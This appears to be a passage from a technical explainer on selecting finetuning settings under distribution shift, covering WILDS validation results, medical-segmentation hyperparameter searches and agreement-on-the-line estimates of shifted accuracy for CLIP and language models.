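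A shifted validation set helps only if its shift resembles the shift the model will face. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three methods designed to make a model rely less on features specific to its training hospitals.

| Training method | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| Group DRO (focuses on the training hospital with the highest loss) | 85.5% | 68.4% |
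| IRM (favours features for which one classifier suits every hospital) | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| CORAL (makes feature statistics similar across hospitals) | 86.2% | 59.5% |

On Camelyon17, the methods that did best at the validation hospital did worst at the test hospital. The validation scores are so close that their order may be due to chance, but that also makes it hard to choose a method by them. Koh and colleagues conclude that some models do well at every hospital, but that one can't reliably identify them from the training and validation data.

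Validation worked better on iWildCam, where the validation data comes from 32 cameras rather than a single hospital. Ordinary training and CORAL were nearly tied on the validation cameras, at 37.4 and 37.0, and were also the two best methods on the test cameras. The other two methods were clearly worse on both sets of cameras.

However, Koh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that found that choosing settings with original validation data led to better shifted accuracy on DomainBed, a collection of other shift datasets. One possible reason is that DomainBed's datasets contain only a few sources, which can differ as much as cartoons and photographs, so a model's score on one source may be a poor predictor of its score on another.

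A small validation set of shifted images can reveal the biggest differences. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 20% of the shifted images. With 500 labelled images, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect an 8-point gap between learning rates but not a 1-point gap between finetuning methods.

CLIP studies on WILDS have chosen their settings in different ways. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues used scores on shifted data, whereas Goyal, Kumar, Singh and their colleagues used accuracy on the original data. In Koh and colleagues' iWildCam experiments, the choice of rule changed the result by 1.2 points, twice FLYP's 0.6-point lead over full finetuning at new cameras. A 0.6-point difference between two papers could therefore come entirely from how they chose their settings.

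### Six searches in medical imaging

Original validation data can also be a fairly good guide. In *Medical Image Segmentation*, Kutlusan and Li (2026) trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, and tested them on images from other sources. They chose every setting using original validation data, but also recorded scores on the shifted data to check afterwards whether they had chosen well.

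Five of six searches missed the best setting on at least one test set. They covered learning rates and the size of the small trainable matrices in LoRA. The models were U-Nets, which are standard networks for outlining objects, and DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels or captions.

The next table shows the learning-rate search for polyp segmentation, in which only DINOv2's bias terms and a small output layer were trained. The scores are Dice coefficients, calculated as twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect outline scores 1.

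| Learning rate | Original validation data | CVC-ColonDB (shifted) | Average of three shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.757 |
| 10⁻² | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.736 |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

This search counts as a miss because the best learning rate on CVC-ColonDB, 3 × 10⁻³, scores 0.009 higher there than the chosen rate. But 3 × 10⁻³ has the worst average across the shifted sets, because it scores 0.118 lower than the chosen rate on another one. All four rates rank in the same order on the original validation data as they do on the shifted average.

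The count of five misses in six therefore overstates the problem. A search counts as a miss if any one test set favours another setting, which can easily happen by chance when several settings are nearly tied. Kutlusan and Li found that repeating a run with the same seed could change a score by 0.013, more than the differences of 0.009 in this search and 0.008 in the skin search. They don't claim that choosing settings on the original validation data measurably lowered scores on shifted data.

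Choosing settings without labelled shifted data may still be harder for CLIP. DINOv2 had not learned to outline anything before finetuning, so a bad learning rate made it perform worse on both original and shifted images. Zero-shot CLIP already has some accuracy on shifted images, which finetuning can reduce, and ImageNet accuracy may not show the drop.

### Estimating shifted accuracy from agreement

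Unlabelled shifted images are often plentiful. For example, a new camera trap can take thousands of photographs before anyone labels one. Baek and colleagues (2022) introduced agreement-on-the-line, a way to estimate accuracy from such images. Saxena and colleagues tested it on finetuned models, including CLIP, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024).

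The method builds on the straight line that often relates original and shifted accuracy on the probit scale, written Φ⁻¹ below. Fitting that line directly requires shifted labels. Agreement, the share of images on which two models predict the same class, doesn't require any. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows one with the same slope *s* and intercept *c*:

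Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = *s* × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + *c*

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) = *s* × Φ⁻¹(original agreement) + *c*

A user can therefore fit the line to agreement between models and use it to estimate their accuracy on the shifted data. Here is an invented example with three models, A, B and C.

| Pair | Original agreement | On the probit scale | Shifted agreement | On the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
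| A and B | 90% | 1.282 | 74.3% | 0.653 |
| A and C | 80% | 0.842 | 60.2% | 0.259 |

The slope is (0.653 − 0.259) / (1.282 − 0.842), or about 0.9, and the intercept is 0.653 − 0.9 × 1.282, or about −0.5. If model A has an original accuracy of 85%, which is 1.036 on the probit scale, its estimated shifted accuracy is 0.9 × 1.036 − 0.5, or about 0.43 on that scale, which is about 67%. In practice, the fit uses many more than two pairs.

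The method works only if the models make different mistakes. If they all misclassify the same sketches in the same way, agreement stays high while accuracy falls. In the example, if agreement were the same on the shifted data as on the original data, the method would estimate a shifted accuracy of 85%. Finetuned models are especially at risk of making the same mistakes because they share a pretrained encoder and often train only briefly.

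### Random heads, data order and data subsets

Saxena and colleagues tried three ways of making finetuned models differ: starting from different random heads, shuffling the training data differently, and training on different random subsets of it. They also varied the training length to get a range of accuracies.

The table shows the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score. If the true accuracy is 60%, an error of 15% means an estimate of 51% or 69%. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

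| Finetuning and shift | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear probing, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| CLIP, full finetuning, CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C | 29.4% | 70.0% | 33.6% |
| Language model, questions about Wikipedia to Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Language model, questions about Wikipedia to Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
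| Language model, MNLI to SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Random heads gave the smallest error in every row. With the other two methods, models tended to agree almost as often on shifted data as on original data, so the estimates missed much of the drop in accuracy. Linear probes on OfficeHome, which has 65 everyday objects in four image styles, showed the same pattern, with errors of 10% to 14% for random heads and 21% to 110% for different data orders.

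Random heads aren't always best, though. For linear probes on the language model GPT-2, data subsets gave a slightly smaller error on SNLI (5.3% compared with 5.9%). Saxena and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the advantage of random heads.

Users can check without labels whether the method is likely to work, because when agreement doesn't follow a line closely, accuracy probably doesn't either. Saxena and colleagues set aside shifts where the agreement line had an *r*² of 0.95 or less. Among the remaining shifts, estimates for CLIP linear probes had errors of 2.0% on CIFAR-10.1, 8.4% on ImageNet-V2 and 14.3% on FMoW. iWildCam and Camelyon17 failed the check, with *r*² values of 0.85 and 0.59, so the method is least reliable on two of the tasks where users most need an estimate.

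### Zero-shot heads and the ranking of settings

If every finetuning run starts from the same zero-shot head, the runs can't differ in their starting heads, the source of variety that worked best. They can still differ in data order or data subsets, which worked less well. Different prompts would give slightly different zero-shot heads, but Saxena and colleagues didn't test whether these differ enough.

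A user could instead finetune several models from random heads, fit the accuracy line to them, and apply it to a model that started from the zero-shot head. This assumes that both kinds lie on the same line. Nam and colleagues' results suggest that they do not, since the starting head changed CLIP's shifted accuracy by several points but its ImageNet accuracy by about one point.

Even a good line helps little in choosing between settings. If its slope is positive, the model with higher original accuracy always gets the higher estimate, so the line ranks settings, including ties, exactly as original validation data does.

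In tests of linear probes on CLIP features, Saxena and colleagues found that models trained with different learning rates and batch sizes all lay on one line relating original accuracy to shifted accuracy, so original accuracy was enough to rank them. In the ImageNet sweep with full finetuning, models trained with some learning rates were several points off the line, so a user needs more than original accuracy to choose between them.

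One version of the method can separate tied models, because it solves for each model's shifted accuracy from all the pairs together. Its estimates correlated at 0.98 with true shifted scores on two question-answering shifts. But the models came from several language-model families and varied widely in ability, so their original scores alone might have ranked them nearly as well.

For tied CLIP models, this version could even choose the wrong model. If most settings damage the model in the same way, the damaged models make similar predictions and the robust one looks like the outlier.

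Confidence-based estimates avoid this problem because they treat each model separately. On ImageNet-V2, one such method had an error of 3.0%, compared with 8.4% for agreement. But Lin and colleagues found that finetuning can make CLIP far too confident on shifted images, so these estimates could rank settings in the wrong order if the settings differ in overconfidence. Saxena and colleagues didn't test either approach on ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, where finetuning harms accuracy most.
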